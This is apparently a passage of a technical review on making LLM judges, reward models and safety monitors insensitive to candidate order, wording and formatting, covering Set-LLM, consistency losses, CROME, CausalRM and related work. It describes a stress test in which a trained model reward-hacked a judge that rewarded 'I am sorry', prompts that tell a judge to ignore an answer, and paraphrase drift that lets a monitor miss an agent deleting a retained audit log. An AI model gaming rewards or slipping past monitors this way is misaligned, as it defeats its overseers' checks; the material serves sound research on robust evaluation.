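The guarantee follows from a theorem about a single attention layer. Write the tokens' vectors as the rows of a matrix X, and let P be the matrix that reorders the rows when the candidates change places. Reordering the candidates has the following effects:

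- The vectors become PX, because each token keeps its position number and so its vector, and only its row changes.
- The attention scores Z between pairs of tokens become PZPᵀ, with rows and columns reordered in the same way.
- The mask M becomes PMPᵀ, because it depends only on which tokens share a candidate.
- The normalised attention weights A, which come from Z and M, therefore become PAPᵀ.

The layer's output is AXW, where W is a fixed matrix of weights. After the reordering it is

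(PAPᵀ)(PX)W = P(AXW)

since PᵀP is the identity. The layer is therefore equivariant. The other operations treat each token separately, so the whole stack of layers is equivariant too. The model's answer comes from tokens after the candidates. These keep their own rows, so the answer is invariant.

Egressy and Stühmer tested each step with Gemma 2B, a small Google language model, on ARC-Challenge, a set of four-option science questions. They fine-tuned every version on the benchmark's training questions, then tested it with all 24 orders of the options. "Extra training" means they trained the model on about 10,000 examples of general instructions before the benchmark's questions.

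| Version of Gemma 2B | Random order | Worst order |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 55.2% | 23.7% |
| Step 1 | 35.7% | 14.8% |
| Steps 1 and 2 | 32.1% | 32.1% |
| Steps 1 to 3 | 51.3% | 51.3% |
| Steps 1 to 4 (Set-LLM) | 57.8% | 57.8% |
| Unchanged, extra training | 56.3% | 26.9% |
| Set-LLM, extra training | 65.0% | 65.0% |

The version with only the first step shows that a causal mask alone is enough to make a model depend on order. The last two rows give the fairest comparison, because both models had the extra training. Set-LLM scored 8.7 points higher in random order and 38.1 points higher in the worst order. The extra training helped Set-LLM far more than the unchanged model, which is consistent with a converted model needing training to adapt to its new structure.

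### Set-LLM against majority voting

Majority voting over all orders also gives an answer that doesn't depend on candidate order, so it is a stricter comparison for Set-LLM than a single run of an ordinary model. On ARC, Gemma 2B with the extra training and voting scored about 60%, five points below Set-LLM. Voting needed 24 times as many runs and took 8,621 seconds to evaluate the benchmark. Set-LLM took 365 seconds, nearly the same as a single run of the unchanged model.

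Over five language models and four benchmarks, Set-LLM was more accurate than voting in 16 of 20 comparisons. It lost in the other four:

| Model and benchmark | Majority vote | Set-LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, ARC | 85.6% | 83.5% |
| Gemma 7B, CommonsenseQA | 85.8% | 84.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC | 85.3% | 84.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ARC | 76.4% | 75.9% |

Gemma 7B also did slightly worse on these two benchmarks than in a single run with random order, so the claim that the design has no trade-off is too strong. All four losses are for the three largest models, and three of them are on ARC, which has the fewest training questions (1,119, compared with 9,741 or more for the others). This may be because larger models lose more when their structure changes and need more examples to recover, but four cases are too few to establish this.

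The converted model also gives different answers from the original. On ARC, Set-LLM agreed with the majority vote of the unchanged Gemma 2B on only 68% of questions. Earlier measurements of a judge's accuracy and its other biases therefore no longer apply after conversion.

### Invariance in real arithmetic

The proofs for PINE and Set-LLM assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. The common 16-bit format BF16 can represent 256 and 258 but not 257, which it rounds to 256. If a program rounds after every addition, then (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. Reordering the candidates changes the order in which attention adds up its terms, so the totals can differ slightly. These differences accumulate over the layers and can change the answer when two candidates are nearly tied.

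Cheng and colleagues measured the effect on the same 75 image questions, using shared positions and blocked attention.

| Model and arithmetic | Same answer in all 24 orders |
|---|---|
| Ordinary LLaVA, 16-bit | 49.3% |
| Ordinary LLaVA, 32-bit | 48.0% |
| Shared positions, 16-bit | 93.3% |
| Shared positions, 32-bit | 100% |
| Shared positions, 16-bit, fixed order of computation | 100% |

With 16-bit arithmetic, a model that is invariant in theory still changed its answer on 5 of the 75 questions. More precise arithmetic did not reduce the ordinary model's order dependence, which is structural. To fix the order of computation, the researchers sorted the options by a hash of their content during the attention calculation, then restored the results to their original order. This made the probabilities exactly equal across all 24 orders. Using 32-bit arithmetic instead left differences of less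 than one in a million, so two extremely close options could still switch ranks.

Egressy and Stühmer trained Set-LLM in 16-bit arithmetic but ran all their tests in 32-bit, where they observed no inconsistencies. They describe the higher precision as crucial and note that it slows each run by a constant factor. Their claim that Set-LLM adds no running time compares both models at the same precision, so a developer who normally runs a judge in 16-bit will see longer running times. Keeping the order of computation fixed avoids the need for higher precision but requires changes to the attention code.

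### Labels that restore the order

The guarantees hold only if each candidate's text stays the same when its position changes. Judge prompts usually break this condition because they label the first answer "A" and the second "B". Swapping the answers then changes both candidates' text, and a model biased towards the letter "A" will favour the first answer even if its design removes position information. Egressy and Stühmer had to remove the option numbers from one benchmark for this reason.

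Cheng and colleagues used 191 questions to test how much option labels contribute to order sensitivity in the ordinary LLaVA model. When the options had letters and the model answered with a letter, it gave the same answer in every order for 17.3% of questions. That share rose to 46.1% when the options kept their letters but the researchers read the answer from the probability of each option's text, and to 61.3% when the options had no letters. Labels therefore accounted for much of the inconsistency, but even without them the model's answer changed with the order on 38.7% of questions.

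Leaving out the labels is easy for multiple-choice questions, since the model can reply "Paris" instead of "B". It is much harder for a judge that compares two 500-word answers, because the judge would have to repeat the winner in full. A developer could instead train the model to output a score at the end of each answer. The developer could also assign labels by content, for example with a hash, so that each answer keeps its label when it moves. This preserves the invariance, but if the judge prefers one label, the answer with that label gets an arbitrary advantage, much as it would with sorting.

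### From multiple choice to judging

Most of the evidence for blocked attention comes from multiple-choice questions. Egressy and Stühmer argue that these resemble a judge's task of picking the best of several plausible responses. They also trained Gemma 2B on each benchmark and tested it on the other three. Set-LLM did best in 10 of 12 cases, which suggests that the benefit isn't tied to one set of questions. But the options in such tests are mostly a few words long, and a model can usually assess one without reading the others. Two long answers may differ in a single step, and with blocked attention, only the tokens after the answers can compare the two versions of that step. Parallel Context Windows did poorly on reasoning pairs, which suggests that this limit could matter, although those judges weren't trained with the new structure.

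In more recent work, Cheng and colleagues also tested a compromise in which the blocks share positions and can attend to each other in both directions. It needs no sorting by importance, and it keeps causal attention inside each block, so the model can still tell which words belong together. When an image and a question swapped places, this version was more accurate than blocked attention in most settings. Both versions lost some accuracy compared with ordinary inference, but the researchers recovered it by training the altered model to imitate the original. This approach would also suit a judge comparing two long answers, but they tested it on questions about images, not on judging.

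| Design | Can candidates attend to each other? | Positions | Extra training | Evidence on judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scoring | No, and no later token compares them | Independent | None for an existing reward model | Extensive |
| Parallel Context Windows | No, but later tokens attend to all | Shared | None | Less accurate than ordinary inference for both judges tested |
| PINE | Yes | Sorted by importance | None | Nine judges on RewardBench, all from 2024 or earlier |
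| Set-LLM | No, but later tokens attend to all | Shared | Fine-tuning | Multiple-choice questions only |
| Shared positions with two-way attention | Yes | Shared | Imitation of the original model | Questions about images only |

A developer who already uses a reward model gains nothing from PINE or Set-LLM. Neither design is available for a pairwise judge behind a provider's interface, since both require changes to the attention calculation. They are most useful to a team that runs its own judge on lists of several candidates, needs the candidates compared with each other and would otherwise need many runs per verdict. Such a team should still test the finished judge in as many orders as is practical, because a label in the template or a rounding error can break a guarantee that holds in theory.

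## Training evaluators to ignore irrelevant changes

PINE and Set-LLM build insensitivity to candidate order into the network itself. Developers can't do the same for wording, because nobody can list every paraphrase of an answer or compute a standard form for it. They can instead collect inputs that deserve the same verdict and train the evaluator to treat them alike.

None of the training methods guarantees that an evaluator will ignore irrelevant changes. Unlike the proof for PINE, which covers every input, a training loss covers only the examples the developer supplied. Even if the loss on those examples reaches zero, a new paraphrase may still change the verdict. Developers can find out how much sensitivity a method removes, and how much it reduces accuracy, only by measuring both.

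### Augmentation and consistency losses

Wu and colleagues used the same paraphrases in two different losses. In their training data, people had given each response a score, so the ordinary loss is a squared error instead of the Bradley-Terry loss:

L = (r(x, y) − s)²

Here s is the human score and r(x, y) is the model's score for response y to prompt x. A language model then writes a paraphrase ỹ of each response. Data augmentation treats the paraphrase as an extra example with the same human score:

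L_aug = (r(x, y) − s)² + (r(x, ỹ) − s)²

Consistency regularisation penalises the gap between the model's own two scores:

L_con = (r(x, y) − s)² + α (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

The penalty weight α was 10 in the main experiment.

Suppose the human score is 3, and the model gives 3 to the original response and 2 to the paraphrase. The augmentation loss is 0 + 1 = 1, and the consistency loss is 0 + 10 × 1 = 10. If the model instead gives both versions a score of 1, the augmentation loss rises to 4 + 4 = 8, while the consistency loss falls to 4 + 0 = 4. The consistency penalty is zero whenever the two scores are equal, even if both are wrong, so only the first term of the consistency loss depends on the human score.

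The two losses have more in common than the formulas suggest. If m is the average of the model's two scores, the augmentation loss can also take the form

L_aug = 2(m − s)² + ½ (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

Augmentation already contains a consistency penalty, with a weight of one half. With α = 10, the regularised loss penalises the same gap 20 times as heavily. Comparing the two methods therefore partly means comparing a weak consistency penalty with a strong one.

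### Results on reWordBench

Wu and colleagues trained an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 on HelpSteer2, a dataset of open-ended conversations in which each response has five human scores, and combined the five predicted scores into one reward. They used Llama-3-70B-Instruct to paraphrase the responses but not the prompts, because paraphrasing the prompts had worked less well in early trials. The table gives the accuracy of the three resulting reward models on the original questions and, after the arrow, on the altered ones.

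| Questions | Ordinary training | Augmentation | Consistency penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 93.0% → 80.8% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% → 54.1% | 67.5% → 54.6% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 79.8% → 72.6% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 85.2% → 67.0% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

With the penalty, the accuracy drop fell by about half, from 15.3 to 7.9 points on Chat and from 16.6 to 8.7 on Chat Hard. These figures overstate the benefit, because part of each reduction came from lower accuracy on the original questions. On Chat, that made up 3.1 points of the reduction, and the other 4.3 came from higher accuracy on the altered questions. On Chat Hard, it made up more than half of the reduction.

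Whether the penalty is worth using therefore depends on what share of the evaluator's inputs resemble the altered questions. On these figures, that share must be at least 42% on Chat, 35% on Reasoning and 54% on Chat Hard for the penalty to raise overall accuracy. On Safety, the penalty doesn't help at any share, because it lowered accuracy on the originals and, on average, on the altered questions. Wu and colleagues consider the altered questions a better guide to real use, since a model could do well on the originals by memorising them. They suggest that the penalty failed on Safety because HelpSteer2 has no safety examples. That can't be the whole explanation, because HelpSteer2 also has no examples aimed at coding or arithmetic, where the penalty helped.

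Training on paraphrases also made the models more robust to other changes. On Chat Hard, the drop caused by all changes except paraphrase fell from 17.1 to 8.9 points, and on Reasoning it fell from 21.9 to 16.6. The drop caused by paraphrase itself barely changed on Chat Hard (6.6 to 6.4 points) and rose on Reasoning (4.9 to 5.5). We would expect the reverse if the model had mainly learned which wordings mean the same. Perhaps the penalty makes the score less responsive to surface detail in general. Consistent with this, a larger α made the model more robust to prompts that contain a copy of the better response and an instruction to ignore it, a change very different from paraphrasing.

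In the test described earlier, which used prompts from RewardBench and UltraFeedback, the regularised reward model's selections also led to better outputs than the ordinary model's in every setting, winning up to 59% of the comparisons. But Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which judged the comparisons, had also written the training paraphrases, so it may favour outputs that suit its own style. The researchers checked that length did not explain the result, and acknowledge that human raters might disagree with the judge.

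### When a penalty damages the reliable cases

The consistency penalty also changes scores that were already correct. In the example with scores of 3 and 2, the original response's score of 3 is correct. The slope of the consistency loss is +20 with respect to that score and −20 with respect to the paraphrase's score, so training pushes the correct score down as strongly as it pushes the wrong one up. With augmentation, the slopes are 0 and −2, so only the wrong score moves. The first term of the consistency loss will later pull the original's score back towards 3, but a network that has to fit many examples may settle on a compromise. This could be one reason accuracy on the original questions fell in all four groups.

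Wang, Yao and colleagues analyse the same problem in language models that answer requests in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026). They want a model to behave the same way whether a request arrives as a multiple-choice question, an ordinary instruction or a role-play designed to get around its training. A program can check a multiple-choice answer, so the reward for it is reliable. The reward for an open-ended answer comes from a judge, which can be wrong.

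Let R_a be the model's average loss on the reliable prompts and R_o its average loss on the open-ended ones. V-REx, an established method for making models behave consistently, adds the variance between them to the overall loss:

L = (R_a + R_o)/2 + λ (R_a − R_o)²/4

Suppose training could change R_a and R_o separately. The slope of L with respect to R_a is then ½ − λ(R_o − R_a)/2, which is negative when λ is greater than 1/(R_o − R_a). If R_a is 0.1 and R_o is 0.5, the slope is negative for any λ above 2.5, so the model can lower its total loss by getting worse at the multiple-choice questions.

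Their remedy, Anchor Invariance Regularization, penalises only the open-ended prompts:

penalty = (R_o − sg[R_a])²

The symbol sg stands for "stop gradient". It makes training treat R_a as a fixed number, so the reliable prompts serve as the anchor and training can reduce the penalty only by changing R_o.

Wang, Yao and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-14B by reinforcement learning with no penalty, the variance penalty or the anchored penalty. The table shows the share of prompts for which the model got every version right. "Familiar" versions came from the same procedure as the training prompts, and "new" versions came from different language models and procedures.

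| Test | No penalty | Variance penalty | Anchored penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, familiar | 71.2% | 35.4% | 84.6% |
| Safety, new | 13.7% | 8.8% | 60.8% |
| Moral dilemmas, familiar | 34.3% | 7.2% | 59.9% |
| Moral dilemmas, new | 14.7% | 3.7% | 47.8% |
| Mathematics, familiar | 64.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% |
| Mathematics, new | 40.7% | 42.5% | 61.1% |

The variance penalty did serious harm on safety and moral questions but little on mathematics, where a program can check most versions of a problem. This is consistent with the explanation that unreliable rewards on some prompts lower performance on prompts with reliable rewards, but doesn't prove it, because each figure combines both kinds of prompt.

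In a stress test, the researchers replaced the judge for open-ended safety prompts with a rule that gave full marks to any answer containing a phrase such as "I am sorry". Without the anchor, the model quickly earned nearly perfect rewards, but a stricter judge rated its answers poorly. With the anchor, the model also satisfied the rule, but it still learned to respond safely.

Anchoring penalises open-ended answers whenever they receive more reward than the anchor, on the assumption that the extra reward is undeserved, which will sometimes be wrong. The stop gradient removes only the direct pressure on the reliable prompts. The same network handles both kinds of prompt, so an update meant for one can still affect the other. When the researchers made the penalty too strong, overall accuracy fell.

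These experiments trained a model that answers requests, not an evaluator, but the idea is easy to adapt to evaluators in principle. A developer who trusts the human score of the original response could replace the penalty in the reWordBench loss with α (r(x, ỹ) − sg[r(x, y)])², so that the penalty adjusts only the paraphrase's score. It is an open question whether this would avoid the loss of accuracy on original questions.

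### Adding changes that should matter

A consistency loss trains an evaluator only on changes that should not alter the verdict. CROME, a method by Srivastava and colleagues, also trains on changes that should alter it. A language model lists the quality attributes for each question and rewrites answers to make one attribute better or worse, for example by inserting a factual error. The reward model learns to prefer the better version through the usual Bradley-Terry loss.

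For invariance, CROME moves two answers to a question that neither of them addresses. Suppose that one answer about ocean animals names two species correctly, while another is longer and contains a mistake. As answers to "How do I change a tyre?", both are useless, so the training data call them a tie. The loss for a tie is

L_tie = −½ [ log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ) ]

where Δ is the difference between the two scores. The loss is smallest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they are two points apart. The model therefore learns that length alone doesn't make an answer better. The developer never has to name length as a problem or edit it directly.

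The method assumes that no difference between two answers matters once they are paired with an irrelevant question, which isn't always true. Instructions for making a weapon remain worse than a polite refusal, even if the user asked about tyres. A tie label on that pair would teach the model to ignore harm. The safety results suggest that such cases did little damage overall, perhaps because the pairs with deliberate improvements and errors outweighed them.

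Srivastava and colleagues trained their models on UltraFeedback, with rewrites by Gemini 2.0 Flash. They compared CROME with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method that also adds comparisons unrelated to the question. The table gives RewardBench accuracy for models based on Gemma-2-9B. "Pairwise" models take both answers as input together, and "separate" models score one answer at a time.

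| Questions and type of model | Ordinary training | RRM | CROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions, pairwise | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
| Safety, pairwise | 77.5% | 74.7% | 87.1% |
| Reasoning, pairwise | 85.9% | 87.3% | 94.4% |
| All questions, separate | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |
| Chat Hard, separate | 58.9% | 69.2% | 65.8% |

CROME clearly improved safety and reasoning, but it did worse than RRM on Chat Hard with this separate-scoring model and with both types of model based on Qwen2.5-7B.

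CROME's advantage in robustness is smaller than its advantage in accuracy. On a reconstruction of reWordBench, the pairwise CROME model did better than the other two on 21 of 23 changes, but it lost 19.8% of its RewardBench accuracy, compared with 21.5% for RRM. In another run, where a smaller open model wrote the rewrites, CROME led RRM by 2.6 points on the original questions and by 3.2 on the altered ones. Most of its lead over RRM on the altered questions therefore comes from being a better reward model in general. CROME led ordinary training by 4.5 points on the original questions and 7.9 on the altered ones, so its gain in robustness over ordinary training is larger.

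The choice of tied pairs also matters. Pairs with an irrelevant question worked best on RewardBench, while rewriting the worse answer to match the content of the better one worked best on reWordBench. Srivastava and colleagues were less satisfied with paraphrases as ties, because paraphrasing can accidentally change the content and doesn't vary style the way real responses do.

Srivastava and colleagues used CROME and the ordinary reward model to choose among several responses, then had GPT-4 compare their choices. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 preferred CROME's choice about two thirds of the time at every number of candidates tested. With ties included, that share rose from 28% with 4 candidates to 45% with 32, because ties became rarer.

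### Splitting the representation

Yang and colleagues change the reward model as well as its training. A reward model normally computes its score from a vector h. Their method, CausalRM, splits h into a causal and a non-causal part, based on their causal graph, and computes the score from only the causal part.

Without further constraints, the network could put everything into the causal part, so CausalRM limits how much information each part can carry. It also trains a decoder to reconstruct h from the two parts together, which discourages the network from discarding information. Finally, it trains a small network, the adversary, to predict people's preferences from the non-causal part. Gradient reversal flips the sign of the adversary's training signal before it reaches the rest of the network, so as the adversary learns to predict preferences, the rest of the network learns to make that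 prediction harder.

The adversary does not stop the causal part from encoding length. If the longer answer is the better one in 90% of the training pairs, then length predicts preferences. Training pushes length out of the non-causal part because the adversary could use it there to predict preferences, so length is likely to end up in the causal part. Only the limit on information works against this, by making the network drop whatever contributes least to its predictions.

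An experiment with a planted bias supports this reading. Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred responses and 20% of the rejected ones in a dialogue dataset. They tested reward models on data where the phrase was equally common in both kinds of response. The table shows how many points of accuracy each model lost compared with training on clean data.

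| Reward model | Test data like the training data | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.4 points | 5.8 points |
| InfoRM (limits information, but has no split) | 4.0 points | 2.5 points |
| CausalRM | 1.7 points | 1.1 points |

CausalRM extends an earlier method, InfoRM. On the data most like the training set, InfoRM achieved about three quarters of CausalRM's improvement over the ordinary model, so limiting information seems to account for most of that improvement. CausalRM was less steady than InfoRM on SHP, a collection of preference data, where it lost 3.6 points and InfoRM lost 0.4.

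On clean data, CausalRM was more accurate on average than the ordinary reward model on mathematics (70.1% against 67.9%) and dialogue (72.3% against 70.6%), but less accurate on MATH, a set of harder problems (58.4% against 60.2%). Yet reinforcement learning with CausalRM raised the share of MATH problems the language model solved from 53.3% to 56.1%, while training with the ordinary reward model lowered it to 50.1%. One possible reason is that accuracy on a fixed set of pairs doesn't show how a reward model will behave once a language model starts to exploit its errors.

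### Learning from a judge's own consistency

Preference labels are expensive, so some developers train a judge on its own verdicts. *ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a generative reward model that reads two answers, writes a critique and names a winner. During training, the model judges each pair eight times, and each verdict counts as −1 for the first answer or +1 for the second. The method adds the average verdict to the average of the labels from earlier rounds of training, and the sign of the sum becomes the new label.

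Suppose five runs choose the first answer (−1) and three choose the second (+1), for an average of −0.25. If the labels from three earlier rounds were +1, +1 and −1, their average is 0.33. The two averages sum to 0.08, so the new label is the second answer, even though most current runs chose the first. The three runs that match the label gain a point, and the other five lose one. Matching runs can also gain a bonus of 0.1 if their critiques resemble those of the other runs. Removing the record of earlier labels lowered average accuracy by about three points, more than removing any other part did.

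Over five benchmarks, the method raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 70.9% to 73.5%, while reinforcement learning with human labels raised it to 72.5%. The method also reduced position bias in the smaller Qwen3-4B. On two of the benchmarks, the average share of pairs that this model judged correctly in both orders rose from 59.9% to 65.2%, compared with 61.3% for training with human labels.

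Part of that gain comes from a general improvement in accuracy. On RewardBench, the 4B judge's standard accuracy rose by 1.7 points, while its accuracy when it must be correct in both orders rose by 4.5, so reduced dependence on order accounts for about 2.8 points. The two measures still differ by 6.1 points, whereas swap averaging would remove the order effect completely.

The improvement is limited because the training signal rewards agreement between repeated runs and between rounds of training, but never compares the judge's choices across the two orders of a pair. A judge that always picked the first answer would agree with itself every time and earn the full reward for its labels. Self-training can therefore reinforce a consistent bias. Liang and colleagues also used human labels more than their description of the method suggests. They never used the labels as training targets, but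 before training they removed every pair on which all eight runs matched the human label.

### Removing a bias after training

Retraining may be unnecessary if a bias lies along a single direction in the reward model's final vector. The method from Fein and colleagues described earlier finds and subtracts such directions in a reward model that is already trained. It needs little data; a few hundred prompts were enough for one experiment.

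A direction found on one kind of text can work on another. After the researchers removed a length direction found on school mathematics, DeBERTa's correlation between length and score on RewardBench 2 fell from 0.61 to 0.07. The correlation for Skywork-V2-Llama rose slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31, as intended, because that model is one of those that penalise long answers too much. To choose among responses to open-ended prompts, however, the researchers found a new direction on similar prompts. Removing it lowered the average correlation between length and score among responses to the same prompt from 0.10 to 0.04.

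The loss in general accuracy appears to be small. Removing the length or position direction lowered the five models' average on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%, and removing the hedging direction left it unchanged. Fein and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy, but their test allowed a loss of up to five points, which is about the full spread among the top five models on the leaderboard. The measured loss of 0.8 points is therefore more informative than the test.

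Removing too much of a direction can destroy useful information. In one test, the researchers added "confidence: low", "confidence: medium" or "confidence: high" to correct answers and noted which label each reward model scored highest. A well-calibrated model should favour high confidence on questions it can answer correctly itself. The table shows how strongly the favoured label correlates with the model's ability to answer correctly, for different amounts of removal. An amount of 1 removes the directions for the confidence labels completely, and 1.5 overshoots.

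| Reward model | None | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen, 8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Allen Institute, 8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama, 8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |

Full removal doubled the correlation for the first model and cut it by more than half for the other two. A developer therefore has to tune how much to remove for each reward model, using data that was not used to find the direction.

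The method fails when a bias shares directions with good judgement, as agreement with the user does. Fein and colleagues found no simple correction for preferences among language models' writing styles either.

### Missed cases and false alarms in safety monitors

None of these experiments trained a safety monitor, and average accuracy is a poor guide to how such training would affect one. Suppose a monitor blocks requests that score 0.5 or more, and gives an unsafe request 0.7 in its original wording and 0.2 after a paraphrase. Penalizing the gap between the scores could move both to 0.45. The monitor would then be consistent on this pair but miss both versions, where it used to catch one. If a safe request scores 0.3 in one wording and 0.9 in another, moving both scores to 0.6 turns one false alarm into two. Keeping the score of a correctly judged original fixed and training the paraphrase's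 score to match it would avoid both errors, provided that the paraphrase hasn't changed what the user is asking for.

Training on reworded unsafe requests can also make a monitor more likely to block any request, safe or unsafe. Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 requests, of which 100 are unsafe. If training halves its false negative rate from 20% to 10% but doubles its false positive rate from 1% to 2%, it catches 10 more unsafe requests and blocks 99 more safe ones. This is worthwhile only if a missed request does at least about ten times as much harm as a false alarm. A developer should report both rates before and after training, separately for original and reworded requests.

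Reward models show mixed results on safety questions. The consistency penalty of Wu and colleagues raised their model's accuracy on paraphrased safety questions by about two points, but lowered it on the originals and on average over all the altered questions. When CROME was used to choose among several responses, harmful prompts led to harmful answers less often than with ordinary training or RRM, and the rate of refusals on harmless prompts was similar. CROME's training data included both changes that should alter the verdict and changes that should not. A team that retrains a monitor on paraphrases can also add pairs in which a small edit makes a safe request unsafe, such as the extra space that turns `rm -rf ~/build` into `rm -rf ~ /build`.

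## What symmetry leaves unsolved

A design that makes a model ignore the order of two responses does not make it ignore their wording. Of the ten reward models that Wu and colleagues tested, seven score each response separately, so they meet the swap condition exactly for every pair. The other three read both responses in one prompt and can violate it. Both kinds lost similar amounts of accuracy when the researchers reworded, respelled or reformatted the text.

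The comparison can't show whether generative models or separate scorers are more sensitive to wording, because the models differ in both size and training. Two of the three generative models have 70 billion parameters, while the separate scorers range from 3 to about 30 billion. Still, seven separate scorers gave unstable verdicts, and even one would be enough to show that exact swap symmetry can coexist with strong sensitivity to wording.

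Swapping two separately scored answers only reverses the sign of the score difference, whatever the scores are, so the swap condition places no restriction on the scores themselves. Suppose a model gives A 5 points and B 4, and a paraphrase of A gets only 3. A wins in both orders before the paraphrase and loses in both orders after it, even though the model meets the swap condition throughout. PINE and Set-LLM have the same limit, because their proofs cover only different orders of the same texts.

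### Text changes that do form a group

The exact methods work for format changes that a program can apply and undo, such as switching between the answer formats in RewardBench's mathematics questions. Switching the final answer between a box and a heading twice restores the original, so the switch forms a group of two, like the swap of two answers. A developer could score each solution in both formats and average the scores. Any fixed bonus for the box would then raise both solutions' averages equally and leave their ranking unchanged.

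The same approach extends to several independent switches, such as straight or curly quotation marks and one or two line breaks between paragraphs. With k switches, each text has 2ᵏ versions, so ten switches give 1,024. Canonicalisation, which sets every switch to a standard position, needs only one run.

The guarantee covers only the formatting changes on the developer's list. A model that gives an answer the same score whether it uses boxes or headings may still score it higher in bold type. The list is never complete, because people and language models keep finding new ways to lay out text.

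### Why paraphrase is not a group

Every transformation in a group has an inverse, so it must map different inputs to different outputs. Paraphrasing programs don't meet this requirement. For example, one could rewrite both "Delete the log files that we no longer need" and "Delete the log files that we no longer use" as "Remove obsolete log files", and the original request couldn't be recovered from the result.

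The proof behind group averaging fails without inverses, because it requires every version of an input to lead to the same complete set of versions. Two wordings of a request lead to different sets of paraphrases, which at best overlap. If a developer averages scores over ten paraphrases of each wording and the two sets share six, the averages can differ by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A group also has to contain the result of applying any two of its members in succession. Small changes in meaning break this rule because they add up. In the coding agent example, this can happen when the user's request that the monitor sees has gone through four rewordings.

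| Version | Request | What the rewording changes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Delete the log files that we no longer need. | |
| 1 | Delete the log files that we no longer use. | "Need" becomes "use" |
| 2 | Delete the log files that nobody is using. | A settled habit becomes the present moment |
| 3 | Delete the log files that aren't in use. | Only the phrasing |
| 4 | Delete the log files that aren't open. | "In use" takes on its technical meaning |

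Suppose the agent deletes last year's audit log, which is closed but has to be kept for inspectors. Under the original request, the monitor should have blocked the deletion. Under version 4, the agent has done exactly what the user asked.

Many reviewers would accept each of the four steps as a paraphrase. If the specification requires the same verdict across every accepted step, then

f(x₀) = f(x₁) = f(x₂) = f(x₃) = f(x₄)

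and the monitor has to treat the original and version 4 alike, which is wrong. A correct monitor must change its verdict somewhere in the chain, even though no single step seems to justify it. Equality carries over from one link to the next, but "means nearly the same" does not. Reordering never causes this problem, because any sequence of reorderings is itself a reordering, and the specification has already ruled it irrelevant.

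A similarity filter on each step doesn't prevent the drift. Such filters usually represent texts as vectors and measure the cosine of the angle between them. A similarity of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees. Four such steps in the same direction add up to about 73 degrees, which leaves a similarity of 0.30 between the first text and the last. If the steps go in unrelated directions, the final similarity is closer to 0.95⁴, or 0.81. If the filter allows a similarity as low as 0.7 at each step, two steps can reduce the similarity to zero.

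The remedy is to compare each version with the original instead of with the version before it. Wu and colleagues do this for their five rounds of back-translation by applying their floor of 0.7 to the final result. They acknowledge that their machine-made rewordings are not strictly guaranteed to be equivalent, though small manual checks looked reasonable. The same rule keeps tolerances from adding up. The imagined monitor's specification lets the score move by 0.05 under a paraphrase. If that allowance applied to each step separately, a chain of four paraphrases could move the score by 0.2.

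### Proposals for symmetries of meaning and morals

A few writers have suggested extending equivariance from geometry to meaning. *Alignment from equivariance II*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes writing moral rules as symmetry conditions, so that changing a morally irrelevant detail of a situation would change an AI system's answer in a fixed way or not at all. The post also describes an objection from Philip Kreer and Nicky Case that moral rules concern what a sentence means, but a language model works with its wording, and a slight rewording can completely change the model's internal representation of the sentence.

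In response, the post proposes a test that uses only the model's inputs and outputs. A user asks the model a question like "Should I do X?" in English, has the model translate the question into German, and then asks the German version. If the model answers "yes" in English and "ja" in German, it is "language-equivariant" on that question. For longer answers, the model also has to judge whether its German answer is a reasonable translation of its English one. The hope is that a set of questions with consistent answers would show what a model means, regardless of phrasing.

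The test would be easy to adapt to an evaluator, for example by giving a judge the same pair of answers in both languages. Like the paraphrase tests, it would measure sensitivity but guarantee nothing about new questions. It can also give a high score to a model that ignores the question, as other consistency tests can. A model that says "yes" at random 90% of the time gives matching answers in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of cases. And because the model being tested does both the translating and the checking, it may miss its own mistakes, so a bilingual person would have to check a sample.

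One commenter on the post sees a more basic difficulty in defining the quantities that should be equivariant. An image has a simple numerical representation whose rotation anyone can calculate, but the commenter finds the equivalent for a language model "fuzzy".

*Moral gauge theory*, another speculative LessWrong post, borrows its mathematics from physics. A gauge symmetry is a freedom to choose a reference separately at each point without changing anything observable. For example, changing the phase of a wave function ψ in quantum mechanics leaves the probability density |ψ|² the same. The post treats a moral framework as such a choice of reference. A reward function would assign a moral value to each text, another mathematical object would translate values between frameworks, and the reward would depend only on quantities that are the same in every framework. The author hopes that such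 a reward would remain reliable on inputs unlike the training data.

In support, the post cites two cases where invariance helped models to generalise. One is a method that discourages an image classifier from recognising cows by the green pasture behind them. The other involves small transformers that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Adding an amount to one number and subtracting it from the other leaves their sum unchanged. This symmetry is exact and already known, whereas a moral symmetry would first have to be found.

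The author raises most of the main objections. The post names no specific symmetry group. Moral frameworks may differ so much that they share no useful common quantity, in which case the author would discard the reward function. No measurement could reveal the correct symmetries, and the author has no firm plan for building an invariant reward function beyond adding a training penalty for evaluations that violate the invariance. That penalty would be a form of consistency regularisation, so the physics would add no guarantee. In the comments, a reader recalls an earlier attempt to apply gauge theory to economics and Timothy Nguyen's critique of it. As the author summarises the critique, the economic theory was valid but trivial, and it depended on a choice that nothing in the theory settled. The author concedes that this dependence is a real difficulty for moral gauge theory too.

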